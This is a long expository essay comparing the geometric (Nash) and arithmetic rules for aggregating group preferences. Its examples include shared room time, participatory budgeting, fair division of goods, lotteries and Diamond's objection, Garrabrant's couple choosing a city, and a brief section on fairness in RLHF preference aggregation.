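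The geometric rule protects groups as well as individuals. No group can take its proportional share of the time and use it to make all its members better off than at the geometric optimum. Economists say that an outcome with this property is in the core.

The proof uses only the inequality behind the geometric rule. With n people of equal weight, it implies that the ratios uᵢ/uᵢ* add up to at most n, where uᵢ* is a person's utility at the optimum and uᵢ is their utility under any alternative. Suppose s people took a fraction s/n of the time and spent it on a mixture of uses that would give each member utility uᵢ if it ran all the time. Each member would then get (s/n)uᵢ. For everyone in the group to gain, (s/n)uᵢ must exceed uᵢ*, so each member's ratio uᵢ/uᵢ* must exceed n/s. The s members' ratios would then add up to more than n, and because nobody else's ratio is negative, so would the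 ratios of all n people, which is impossible.

The proof assumes that utility is proportional to time and that having no time is everyone's zero point. If people have unequal weights, the group's total weight replaces s/n. For a group of one, the guarantee gives each person at least 1/n of the utility they would have if they controlled the room completely. For the four chess players, it gives them at least 40 percent of the room's time.

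A group can benefit even if its members' tastes differ. Suppose each of its s members would have a utility of 1 if one particular use ran all the time. By the same inequality, the numbers 1/uᵢ* for these members add up to at most n. Their harmonic mean utility, which is s divided by that sum, is therefore at least s/n. The arithmetic mean is never smaller than the harmonic mean, so the group's average utility is also at least s/n. Aziz and colleagues call this average fair share.

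A cruder way to protect groups would be to let each person control a tenth of the time. Suppose the room could also show films, and everyone would enjoy films two-thirds as much as their favourite use. If each person spent their tenth on their favourite, the music lovers would have a utility of 0.6 and the chess players 0.4. Under the geometric rule, the room would show films all the time, giving everyone 0.67. Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016) use a similar example in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* to show that dividing up control can leave everyone worse off than necessary.

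### What the arithmetic rule offers instead

The arithmetic rule has no such guarantee, since the chess players get nothing, although their share of the time would be worth 0.4 to each of them. It maximizes total utility, and therefore the average. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten expects a utility of 0.6 under the arithmetic rule, 0.52 under the geometric rule and 0.5 if the group maximizes the minimum. A person who belongs to many clubs and is usually in the majority may well prefer the arithmetic rule, but someone with unusual tastes, who would lose in one club after another, has no reason to agree.

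Adding also ensures that nobody can gain by lying about their tastes when people report only which uses they like. It then amounts to approval voting, in which the use with the most approvals wins. Anna Bogomolnaia, Hervé Moulin and Richard Stong proved in 2005 that no rule can combine this property with Pareto optimality and a guaranteed utility of 1/n for each person. The arithmetic rule lacks the guarantee, while the geometric rule provides it but can let people gain by lying.

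Aziz and colleagues also study a rule that gives up Pareto optimality. Each person controls 1/n of the time and spends it on the use they like that has the most support from others. Nobody gains by lying, and people with identical tastes get at least their proportional share. But the results can be wasteful. Suppose five people share time among four uses. Persons 3 and 4 like use A, persons 3 and 5 like B, persons 1 and 4 like C, and persons 1, 2 and 5 like D. The rule gives A 20 percent of the time, B and C 10 percent each, and D 60 percent. Moving B's time to A and C's time to D would make person 2 better off and nobody worse off.

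### Shared budgets

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget, which can be divided like time in the room. Fain and colleagues argue that a fair division is in the core, meaning that no group of residents could use its proportional share of the money to make all its members better off. They showed that the geometric rule always finds such a division if utilities are concave (extra money never becomes more valuable as funding grows) and if multiplying all spending by some number multiplies everyone's utility by the same number.

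The proof uses an imaginary market called a Lindahl equilibrium. Each person gets an equal share of the budget and faces personal prices for the projects, set so that everyone chooses the same spending plan. In the room, each person has a budget of 0.1. A music lover pays 1/6 per unit of music and nothing for chess, so the budget buys 0.6 units of music. A chess player pays 1/4 per unit of chess and nothing for music, so the budget buys 0.4 units of chess. Together, the six music lovers pay the full price of music, and the four chess players pay the full price of chess.

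The assumption about multiplying all spending fails when a project can use only a limited amount of money, and the geometric rule can then choose an outcome outside the core. Projects that must be funded fully or not at all cause further difficulties. The same problem arises in committee elections, where a group with a quarter of the votes might claim a quarter of the seats. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) proves that a committee in the core always exists if there are at most eight voters.

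*Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) considers people who contribute their own money. Italian taxpayers, for example, can direct 0.5 percent of their income tax to an organization of their choice, and more than 10 million did so in 2017. If they could list several organizations, maximizing the sum of their utilities would usually send all the money to the most popular one. Taxpayers who considered that organization worthless would stop taking part.

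Brandl and colleagues used the geometric rule with weights proportional to contributions. They proved that the resulting budget can always be split so that each person's money goes only to projects that person values. They also proved that if someone contributes an extra euro, spending on projects they value rises by at least a euro.

Suppose Ann and Ben contribute €1 each. Ann cares only about an animal shelter and gets 1 unit of utility for every euro it receives. Ben gets 1 unit per euro for the shelter and 3 per euro for a library. The geometric rule gives the shelter €1.50 and the library €0.50, so Ann's euro goes to the shelter and Ben's is split equally between the two. The arithmetic rule spends both euros on the library, including Ann's.

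Ben may still have reason to complain. His utility is 3 under the geometric rule, but it would be 4 if Ann gave her euro to the shelter and he gave his directly to the library. Under the theorem, any project he values at all is an acceptable use of his money. Brandl and colleagues proved that no Pareto-optimal rule can always make contributing as good for each person as spending the money on their own favourite. The geometric rule therefore suits people already committed to a common fund better than people who can easily give elsewhere.

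### Dividing goods

Everyone in the room shares the result, but when people divide private goods, each person can compare their bundle with someone else's. An allocation is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own.

Suppose Ann and Ben divide a sack of flour and a jar of honey. The flour is worth 8 to Ann and 6 to Ben, and the honey is worth 2 to Ann and 4 to Ben. The arithmetic rule gives Ann the flour and Ben the honey. Ben then envies Ann, because he values her flour at 6 and his honey at only 4. The geometric rule gives Ann five-sixths of the flour and Ben everything else. Ann's utility is then 6.67 and Ben's is 5, and neither envies the other.

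The economist Hal Varian proposed dividing such goods through an imaginary market, known as competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Everyone gets the same amount of pretend money, say $1, and prices are set so that people's favourite affordable bundles use up all the goods. Nobody envies another person's bundle, because they could have bought it. If people can divide the goods freely and each person's utility is proportional to the amounts they receive, the equilibrium allocations are exactly those that maximize the product of utilities. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale had already shown how to find them by maximizing the sum of the logarithms of utilities.

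The prices come from the geometric optimum. If Ann receives some of a good, its price is her value for the whole good divided by her total utility. The flour therefore costs 8/6.67 = $1.20. The same calculation for Ben gives a price of 4/5 = $0.80 for the honey. Ann pays $1 for five-sixths of the flour, and Ben pays $0.20 for the rest and $0.80 for the honey. Both get the best value for their money. If someone else had a higher ratio of value to total utility for a good, moving a little of it to that person would raise the product of their utilities.

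Most inheritances include things that people can't split. If two siblings want the only piano, one will envy the other. Envy-freeness up to one good is a weaker standard that allows Ann to envy Ben only if removing some single item from his bundle would end her envy. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) proves that every allocation that maximizes the product meets this standard and is Pareto-optimal, if a bundle's value is the sum of the values of its items.

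To see why, suppose Ann would still envy Ben if he gave up any single item. Let A be the value of her own bundle to her and B the value of his bundle to her. Among Ben's items that Ann values, choose the one that costs Ben least per unit of value to Ann, and let g be its value to her. Ben loses at most a fraction g/B of his utility by giving it up, because no other item of his would be a better bargain. Moving the item therefore multiplies the product of their utilities by at least

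(B − g)(A + g) / (AB)

This is greater than 1 whenever B − g is greater than A, which is what Ann's remaining envy means. So the original allocation didn't maximize the product.

Siblings who take turns choosing items also reach envy-freeness up to one good, but they may miss trades that would benefit both. Maximizing the sum or the minimum can fail to achieve this standard. The fair-division website Spliddit adopted the geometric rule in 2016, after a user asked why its previous method had given one person three of five equally valuable items and two others one each. The geometric rule gives them two, two and one, because 2 × 2 × 1 is more than 3 × 1 × 1.

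The geometric rule does less well on another standard, the maximin share. This is the value a person could secure by dividing the goods into n bundles and taking the one that is worst for them. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the geometric rule gives everyone at least a fraction

2 / (1 + √(4n − 3))

of their maximin share, and that no higher fraction is guaranteed. For two people it is about 62 percent, for three it is half, and for seven it is a third.

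With three people, Ann can end up with barely more than half of her maximin share. Suppose she values a clock at 100, each of two paintings at 199 and each of two vases at 49. Ben wants only the first painting, worth 2 to him, and the first vase, worth 1. Cora wants only the second painting and the second vase, also worth 2 and 1 to her. The geometric rule gives Ann only the clock, for a product of 100 × 3 × 3 = 900. Giving her a painting as well would reduce the product to 299 × 1 × 3 = 897. But if Ann divided the items into three bundles, she could put the clock and both vases in one, worth 198, and a painting in each of the others, worth 199, so her maximin share is 198.

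Such cases seem to be rare in practice. In 1,281 real divisions recorded on Spliddit, the geometric rule gave everyone their full maximin share more than 95 percent of the time, and never gave anyone less than three-quarters of that share.

### Why other formulas fail

In *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods* (2022), Suksompong proved that among rules that maximize a sum of some function of each party's utility, only the geometric rule guarantees envy-freeness up to one good. Yuen and Suksompong extended this result to rules that maximize any function of the parties' utilities, not just sums, in *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare* (2023).

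Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, studied rules that maximize a continuous function that rises whenever any party's positive utility does. They proved that, for any number of parties n and any fixed number k, even one as large as ten, only the geometric rule among these guarantees that envy disappears after removing k goods. The theorem covers cases in which every party can get something. It also holds for a weaker standard, on which each party would have at least 1/n of the total value after receiving k more goods.

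For example, suppose Ann and Ben divide 300 identical tokens, each worth 2 to Ann and 1 to Ben. The geometric rule gives them 150 each, while the arithmetic rule gives Ann all 300. Maximizing the sum of the square roots of their utilities gives Ann 200 and Ben 100, and maximizing the minimum utility gives Ann 100 and Ben 200. With 3,000 tokens, the gaps under the last three rules are ten times as large, so removing a fixed number of tokens from the larger share can't end the envy in every case. The geometric rule avoids this because only its choice doesn't depend on the units used to measure each person's utility.

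Restricting the possible utilities can allow other rules to guarantee envy-freeness up to one good. *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* (Celine, Suksompong and Yuen, 2024) identifies several that do so if all utilities are whole numbers. One of them scores a utility of n as 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For large utilities, this is close to a logarithm plus a constant, so the rule is closer to the geometric rule than it first appears.

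### The price of fairness

Protecting minorities can reduce total utility. According to *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025), Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis introduced the price of fairness in 2011 to measure this loss as a fraction of the highest possible total. For the ten people sharing a room, the geometric rule lowers the total from 6 to 5.2, so the price of fairness is 13 percent.

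Bertsimas and his co-authors proved that if all n parties have the same highest achievable utility and can mix options freely, the price of the geometric rule is at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n

With nine parties, this is 1 − 5/9, or about 44 percent. The loss reaches this limit when three of nine people want music and each of the other six wants a different activity that nobody else likes. Playing music all the time gives a total utility of 3. The geometric rule gives music a third of the time and each other activity a ninth, for a total of 3 × 1/3 + 6 × 1/9 ≈ 1.67. The corresponding limit for maximizing the minimum is 1 − 4n/(n + 1)², which is 64 percent for nine parties.

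These limits rise with the number of parties, and for a hundred parties the geometric rule could reduce the total by 81 percent. Typical losses are much smaller. Aziz and colleagues simulated groups of 3 to 20 people with random likes and dislikes. On average, the geometric rule achieved between 88 and 98 percent of the highest total, depending on the numbers of people and options, and the worst case was about 70 percent. Fain and colleagues computed core allocations for real participatory budgeting votes and found that they matched the allocations with the highest total.

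A price of fairness is meaningful only if the utilities are in comparable units. It can be measured in hours of room use, but if two siblings each distribute 1,000 points over their parents' furniture, a drop of 100 points in the total may not correspond to any definite loss.

### Feedback from people who disagree

Developers of language models often ask people which of two answers they prefer, then use these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. They usually combine everyone's choices into a single reward model. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) argue in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* that this lets majority groups dominate. In a controlled experiment, learning each group's preferences separately raised overall accuracy from 46.9 to 67.9 percent and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9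 to 9.6 percentage points. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes how further training can magnify an imbalance, because the language model increasingly produces the few answers that score highest. A modest majority among the people giving feedback can then determine nearly all the answers.

Several proposed remedies resemble the other ways of sharing the room. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims to make a model's behaviour proportional to the share of people who hold each preference, while other methods maximize the satisfaction of the worst-served group. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that give people no reason to misreport their preferences. Its main example is choosing one person at random to decide. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that all these rules express different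 moral priorities, so we can't choose between them on predictive accuracy alone.

### Where the geometric rule's protection fails

If three siblings inherit two paintings, at least one of them must get nothing, so the product of their utilities is zero under every allocation. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore first find a largest possible set of people who can all get something, and then maximize the product for that set. The result is still envy-free up to one good, because the sibling with nothing envies people who have only one painting each. But the calculation doesn't determine which sibling to leave out.

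The guarantee also depends on the form of people's preferences. If some items are worth more together, such as a pair of candlesticks, there may be no allocation that is both Pareto-optimal and envy-free up to one good. Extra constraints can also weaken the guarantee. When everyone must receive the same number of items, *Fairness under Equal-Sized Bundles* (2025) shows that the allocation that maximizes the product is still Pareto-optimal, but proves only half of a related fairness standard.

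People can also exploit the protection the geometric rule gives to those who would otherwise get little. Suppose nine people want only music, while Ann would get a utility of 1 from music all the time and 2 from chess all the time. If everyone is honest, the rule gives music all the time, and Ann's utility is 1. If she claims to care only about chess, chess gets 10 percent of the time. Her true utility is then 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, because she still enjoys the music.

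One defence is to keep people out of activities they say they don't like. Ann would then have only 0.2, so she would no longer gain by lying. Aziz and colleagues proved that if people report only likes and dislikes, nobody can gain by lying under this defence when a group maximizes the minimum. The defence doesn't fully protect the geometric rule, although their smallest example of a lie that helps the liar involves 36 people and came from a computer search. For private goods that each person either wants or doesn't, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues showed in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* that the geometric rule, with a suitable way of breaking ties, gives neither individuals nor groups any reason to lie.

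Finding the geometric optimum can also be difficult. For time, money and other divisible goods, standard methods can approximate it to any desired accuracy. For indivisible goods the problem is NP-hard, and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the highest product in every case. Spliddit's program still solved examples with 50 people and 150 goods in under 30 seconds. Larger problems may require an approximation, and *Improving Nash Social Welfare Approximations* points out that existing approximation algorithms do not preserve all the fairness guarantees of the exact optimum. An allocation with nearly the highest product can leave one sibling envying another even if several items were removed from the other's share.

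## Choosing by lottery and giving up the independence axiom

Two siblings who inherit one piano can't divide it, but they can toss a coin for it. Suppose the sibling who gets the piano has a utility of 1 and the other has a utility of 0. A coin toss then gives each an expected utility of 0.5. Their expected utilities add up to 1 whether they toss a coin or give the piano to one of them outright, so the arithmetic rule ranks these options equally. The geometric mean of their expected utilities is 0.5 for the coin toss and 0 if either sibling is given the piano outright, so the geometric rule ranks the coin toss strictly higher.

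Under the arithmetic rule, a lottery can never beat all of its outcomes. Suppose a lottery yields option X with probability p and option Y otherwise. Each party's expected utility is a weighted average of its utilities under X and Y, and the arithmetic mean A averages these again, so

A(lottery) = p × A(X) + (1 − p) × A(Y)

This is never higher than the larger of A(X) and A(Y). For the geometric mean G, there is only an inequality:

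G(lottery) ≥ p × G(X) + (1 − p) × G(Y)

If all the utilities are positive, the two sides are equal only when everyone's utility under Y is the same multiple of their utility under X. Otherwise the lottery scores higher than the average of its outcomes' scores. When X and Y have similar scores but favour different parties, the lottery can score higher than either.

### Diamond's example

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group obeys the independence axiom. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, challenged this with an example much like the piano. A government has one indivisible good and two citizens with equal claims to it. The government can give the good to the first citizen or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If the good does equally well with either citizen, the independence axiom implies that the toss is no better than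 giving it to the first, because the toss only replaces a half chance that the first citizen gets it with an equally good half chance that the second does. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives the second citizen a "fair shake". Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, describe the same choice with one donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long.

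*Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal 1992) recounts the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. The judge said that the crew should have drawn lots, because a draw treats people with equal rights equally and guards against partiality. Only the first reason supports Diamond. The second is compatible with the independence axiom, since less corruption is an ordinary benefit.

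One reply to Diamond is that his government would keep tossing the coin and never hand over the good. Once the first citizen wins the toss, the product of the citizens' chances is 0 if the government gives them the good and 0.25 if it tosses again, and the same comparison applies after every later toss. Epstein and Segal answer that the two citizens no longer have equal claims, because the second has already had a fair chance. Before the first toss, a plan to accept its result gives each citizen a 50 percent chance, for a product of 0.25. A plan to toss again only if the first citizen wins gives them chances of 25 and 75 percent, which lowers the product to 0.19. A government that takes the first toss into account therefore has no reason to repeat it.

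Harsanyi replied in 1975 that official lotteries are superfluous, because we have all taken part in the "great biological lottery produced by nature". For example, hardly anyone thinks a government should redistribute genes at random. Epstein and Segal agree, and give the same explanation as before. Viewed from before birth, everyone has already had a chance of good genes, so a second draw adds nothing.

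This answer depends on the time at which one assesses people's chances. If a country always drafted green-eyed people into the army, that would also be a lottery when viewed from before birth. Epstein and Segal say that a draft lottery is better only if society is otherwise indifferent about whom to draft, and their theory leaves open whether it is. They show that Diamond's view is consistent, but they don't show when someone is still owed a lottery.

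The philosopher John Broome suggested including the fairness of the procedure in the description of the outcome. Getting a kidney after a fair draw is then a different outcome from getting it because an official chose you, and preferring the draw no longer violates the axiom. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that outcomes need careful descriptions, but point out that this leaves open which descriptions to use and whether they can avoid contradictions. Broome's approach could also weaken the axiom, which restricts how someone ranks lotteries that share an outcome. If every outcome includes a record of the lottery that produced it, different lotteries have no outcomes in common, and the axiom rules out very little.

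Bradley and Stefánsson also consider patients who don't maximize expected utility. If each patient values the kidney at 1 and a 50% chance of it at 0.6, the coin toss has a total value of 1.2, so even someone who adds up the patients' values should prefer it. But risk-averse patients might value that chance at less than 0.5, and then the toss would lower the total. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that the most popular alternatives to expected utility theory can't easily explain the appeal of the toss. They prefer a theory in which people can value chances for their own sake. The geometric rule recommends the toss without any such assumption about the patients.

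### Choosing the odds

A group that prefers lotteries need not adopt the geometric rule, since other rules that favour an even spread of expected utility also lead to lotteries, though the odds can differ. *Fair Bias* (Segal 2004) compares the product of utilities with the sum of their square roots. Suppose a good is worth 30 to one person and 15 to another, and the first gets it with probability p. The product, 30p × 15(1 − p), is highest at p = 1/2, as it would be whatever the good was worth to each person. The sum of the square roots is highest at p = 2/3, so each person's chance is proportional to their benefit.

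Segal prefers the square-root rule. In one of his examples, a volcano is about to erupt on an island with 100 people at the north end and 50 at the south end, and a rescue boat can make only one trip. If the boat has 50 seats, it goes north with probability 2/3 under both rules, which gives everyone a one-in-three chance of rescue. If it has 100 seats, going south would leave half of them empty. The probability of going north is still 2/3 under the geometric rule, but rises to 4/5 under the square-root rule.

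The geometric rule does even worse with 1,001 islands, one with 1,000 people and the rest with one person each. If the boat has 1,000 seats and can visit one island, the rule gives it only a 50 percent chance of going to the large island. Otherwise, the boat picks up one person.

Survival provides a common unit in these cases, as it does with Moulin's sinking boats. The siblings with the piano have no such unit, so equal odds are easier to defend for them than odds that favor whoever claims to care more.

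Epstein and Segal favour a different restriction on the odds. They argue that if a group is indifferent between X and Y, it should also be indifferent between a lottery that favours X by two to one and a lottery that favours Y by two to one. The geometric rule meets this condition for two parties with equal weights, but may not for three. Utilities of (1, 1, 4) and (2, 2, 1) both have a product of 4, but a lottery with a 75 percent chance of the second option scores 5.36, and one with a 75 percent chance of the first scores 5.08. Two of the three people prefer the second option, so the higher score for the lottery that favours it reflects the same proportionality that gave the six music lovers more time than the four chess players.

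### A couple choosing where to live

Garrabrant illustrates the violation of the independence axiom with the example of a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80 percent chance of being offered a job in California, which would be far better for him and about as good as Boston for her. They will find out next week, but want to decide now where to go if he doesn't get the job. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but the numbers below fit his story. Alice and Bob have equal weights.

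| Option | Alice | Bob | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Boston | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Atlanta or Boston, 50:50 | 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| California | 2 | 20 | 22 | 40 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 2.4 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 39.36 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 2 | 17 | 19 | 34 |

Without California, Boston beats Atlanta by 10 to 8, and an even lottery between them beats both. The best lottery gives Boston a two-thirds chance and scores 10.67. With an 80 percent chance of California, Atlanta becomes the better fallback, by 39.36 to 34, and no lottery between the two cities improves on it. The last two plans in the table include the same chance of California, so under the independence axiom that chance shouldn't affect how Atlanta compares with Boston.

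The reversal occurs because the geometric rule responds to percentage changes in expected utility. If California is impossible, moving from Atlanta to Boston cuts Alice's utility by 50 percent and raises Bob's by 150 percent. When they are choosing a fallback, the same change cuts Alice's expected utility by 17 percent, from 2.4 to 2, and raises Bob's by only 4 percent, from 16.4 to 17, because he already expects so much from California.

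Under the sum, Boston never falls behind Atlanta. Boston's lead is 1 minus the chance of California, so the lead is 1 when California is impossible, 0.2 when it has an 80 percent chance, and zero only when it is certain. Under the geometric rule, Atlanta becomes the better fallback once the chance of California exceeds one in eighteen.

### Why one geometric mean isn't enough

Garrabrant defines an agent as geometrically rational if there is some probability distribution over utility functions such that the agent considers lottery M at least as good as lottery L exactly when

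G[E(U | L)] ≤ G[E(U | M)]

Here E(U | L) is the expected value of the utility function U under lottery L, and G is the geometric mean over the utility functions, weighted by their probabilities. For the couple, Alice's and Bob's utility functions each have probability one half. If a single function has probability one, the definition reduces to ordinary expected utility maximization. Geometric rationality is therefore a weaker requirement than von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Garrabrant offers the definition only for this argument and doesn't consider it good enough in general.

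It might seem that any agent who maximizes a geometric mean must violate the independence axiom. StrivingForLegibility (2024), in *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations*, proves otherwise. Many kinds of mean have the form

M = f⁻¹(E[f(V)])

where V is the value of an outcome and f is an increasing function. To calculate such a mean, one applies f to each value, takes the expected value, and then reverses f. With f(V) = log V the result is the geometric mean, and with f(V) = −1/V it is the harmonic mean. Reversing f doesn't change which lottery scores highest, so maximizing M is the same as maximizing the expected value of f(V). But f(V) is just another utility function, so the agent obeys the independence axiom after all. A Kelly bettor, for example, is an expected utility maximizer whose utility is the logarithm of wealth.

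Using the same mean twice doesn't help either. If the couple take an arithmetic mean over the possible cities and then another over Alice and Bob, they get one arithmetic mean over every combination of person and city, with the weights and probabilities multiplied together. This is why adding satisfies the axiom. Two geometric means also combine into one. The even lottery between Atlanta and Boston, measured as a product, would then score √(8 × 10) ≈ 8.94, between the scores of the two cities.

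To prefer the lottery, the couple must first calculate each partner's expected utility and then take the geometric mean of the two. If they instead calculated the geometric mean for each outcome and then averaged these scores over the possible outcomes, every outcome would have a fixed score, so the independence axiom would hold. But this method can overrule a unanimous preference. If the siblings could sell their piano for an amount worth 0.1 to each, selling would score 0.1 and tossing a coin for it would score 0, although both siblings would rather toss the coin. Calculating expected utilities first avoids this problem but violates the independence axiom. By Harsanyi's theorem, a group that wants to respect both the axiom and its members' unanimous preferences has to add their utilities.

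### Paying to switch

A common argument for the independence axiom is that someone can take money from anyone who violates it. Garrabrant describes how this might happen to the couple.

1. Before Bob hears about the job, someone offers the couple a choice between two policies. Both send them to California if possible, but one has Atlanta as the fallback and the other has Boston. They choose Atlanta.
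2. Bob doesn't get the job.
3. The couple now compare Atlanta with Boston. Boston has the higher product, 10 against 8, so they pay a penny to switch.
4. They end up in Boston, which they could have chosen as their fallback for free.

A slightly different version guarantees a loss. Suppose the couple start with the Boston policy and pay a penny to exchange it for the Atlanta policy. If Bob gets the job, they move to California and have wasted a penny. If he doesn't, they pay another penny to switch back to Boston. Either way, they end up where they would have gone under the original policy, with less money.

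Garrabrant replies that the couple would refuse to pay at step 3. If California had never been possible, they would pay a penny to live in Boston instead of Atlanta. But Bob gets so much of what he wants in the worlds where he got the job that he can accept a loss in this one. Garrabrant calls this being updateless, meaning that the couple keep following the policy they chose before the news instead of choosing again from the remaining options. He thinks this makes sense even if they never discussed a fallback, because they can work out which one they would have chosen and follow that.

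The couple could also adapt Broome's reply and treat living in Atlanta after losing a chance of California as a different outcome from simply living in Atlanta. They would also have to distinguish between lost chances of different sizes, because they go to Atlanta after losing an 80 percent chance but to Boston after losing a 5 percent chance.

### What keeping to a policy demands

Resolute choice, in philosophy, means carrying out an earlier plan even when one would now choose differently. The alternative is to consider only the outcomes that are still possible. The two approaches lead to the same choices for anyone who obeys the independence axiom, but can lead to different ones for a group that doesn't.

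Epstein and Segal give an example in which reconsidering after a lottery lowers everyone's expected utility. Two people have to allocate one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to either person, and two units are worth 3. Under the geometric rule, they toss a coin for the health and take one unit of money each, so each has an expected utility of 7. After the toss, the winner has 12 and the loser 2, for a product of 24. Giving the loser both units of money would change this to 10 and 3, for a product of 30, so that is what they do if they apply the rule again. Before the toss, each person's expected utility from this plan is only 6.5.

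But the same thing would happen whoever won, so each person's expected utility before the toss would be only 6.5, and both would rather keep to the original plan. A group that reapplies the geometric rule after every piece of news can therefore make all its members worse off by their own estimates. This is a more serious problem than losing a small sum to an outsider who exploits the group, because it can happen without any outsider.

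Epstein and Segal conclude that the group should change its rule after the toss to take account of what each person might have had. They cite a similar argument that Mark Machina makes for individuals. They consider the argument much stronger for groups, which have to be fair to their members.

For the couple, this change is simple to calculate. When Bob doesn't get the job, they should choose the city with the highest value of

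(Alice's utility + 8) × (Bob's utility + 80)

The chance of California was four times the chance of no offer, so the number added to each person's utility is four times the utility they would have had in California. Atlanta scores 12 × 82 = 984 and Boston scores 10 × 85 = 850, so they go to Atlanta as planned. The lost chance has the same effect as moving each person's zero point further away, and Bob's is now so far away that he has little influence. If the chance of California had been 99 percent, they would nearly be adding their utilities, with each unit of Alice's counting ten times as much as each unit of Bob's.

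The couple therefore have to remember their lost chances and agree on how large they were. After the bad news, Bob would benefit from saying that he never had much chance of getting the job. If he could persuade Alice that his chance had been only 5 percent, they would move to Boston. A public lottery avoids this dispute because everyone knows the odds before the draw.

They also have to decide how far back to go. Suppose that a year ago Alice had a 50 percent chance of a job in Toronto, which would have given her a utility of 20 and Bob 2, and that this fell through too. If they start counting now, the products are still 39.36 for Atlanta and 34 for Boston. If they start a year ago, the expected utilities are (11.2, 9.2) with Atlanta as the fallback and (11, 9.5) with Boston, so Boston has the higher product, 104.5 to 103. Neither date is obviously right. Going back to before the parties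 were born is also difficult, because they would have to assign utilities to worlds in which some of them never exist.

Resolute choice can also mean refusing to help someone who is worse off. In the health example, the loser has 2 and the winner has 12, and the loser gets no extra money. Someone who thinks the badly off have a stronger claim may object that having had a chance of winning is no use to someone who has lost. The best answer is that the loser accepted the toss and would have kept the money after winning. This answer is convincing when people agree to a lottery in advance, but much less so when the lottery was an accident of birth.

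Finally, Alice and Bob need a way to enforce the policy. Once Bob loses the job, Boston is worth 5 to him and Atlanta only 2, so he has a reason to break the agreement. If Alice expects him to insist on Boston, the Atlanta policy isn't really available, and they can plan only on Boston as a fallback. They would then avoid paying to switch but lose the plan that scored highest. To keep that plan, they could pay a deposit on a house in Atlanta before Bob hears about the job. The deposit would have to be large enough that he would no longer want to back out.

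## Why parts of one agent may exploit one another

Alice and Bob went to Atlanta because each of them still counted separately within the couple. If they had added their utilities, their fallback would have been Boston, and Alice would have had no claim to anything in return. People often treat their own desires as if they were added together in this way. Someone who works through lunch to finish a report frustrates one desire for the sake of another, and hardly anyone thinks the desire for lunch was entitled to part of the day.

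### A rule with two levels

Garrabrant's proposal leaves room for both attitudes. We first sort the parties into clusters and let each cluster's weight W be the sum of its members' weights. Within a cluster, we take the weighted arithmetic mean of the members' expected utilities, U. We then choose the option with the highest

U₁^W₁ × U₂^W₂ × … × Uₘ^Wₘ

where m is the number of clusters. If every party is its own cluster, this is the geometric rule. If there is only one cluster, it is the arithmetic rule.

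Suppose P1, P2 and Q have equal weights and divide one unit of studio time. On a common scale, the full unit is worth 3 to P1, 1 to P2 and 1 to Q.

| Clusters | Time for P1, P2, Q | Utility of P1, P2, Q |
|---|---|---|
| Each party alone | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 1/3, 1/3 |
| P1 with P2, Q alone | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 2, 0, 1/3 |
| All three together | 1, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |

In the second row, the cluster does best by giving all its time to P1. The cluster's mean utility from s units of time is then 1.5s, so the rule maximizes (1.5s)^(2/3) × (1 − s)^(1/3), which is highest when s is 2/3. The total utility of P1 and P2 rises from 4/3 to 2, but P2 gets nothing, so P1 exploits P2 in Garrabrant's sense.

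Q still gets a third because the cluster's weight is only the sum of its members' weights. But outsiders can lose from a merger. Suppose the three share a room. Music all the time is worth 3 to P1, and chess all the time is worth 1 each to P2 and Q. If each party is separate, chess gets two-thirds of the time. If P1 and P2 form a cluster, chess gets only half, because within the cluster P1's stronger taste for music outweighs P2's taste for chess. Q's utility falls from 2/3 to 1/2, so Q has an interest in whether P1 and P2 form a cluster.

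A line within which the parties multiplied would have no effect, since two geometric means combine into one. Only adding needs a boundary.

In *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, Garrabrant interprets a cluster as one person whose parts may exploit each other. He points out that Nash's solution already contains such clusters. It averages each person's utility over their possible futures before multiplying across people, so it can worsen one of Ann's possible futures to improve another. This interpretation explains what a cluster permits, but not why P1 and P2 should count as one person.

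### Compensation

One answer is that P1 can pay P2. Clustering raises P1's utility by 1 and lowers P2's by 1/3. If P1 then gives P2 something they both value at 2/3, their utilities become 4/3 and 2/3, and both are better off than when they were separate. The payment has to be in something like money rather than studio time, because P2 would need a third of a unit of studio time just to get back to 1/3, and that would restore the original division.

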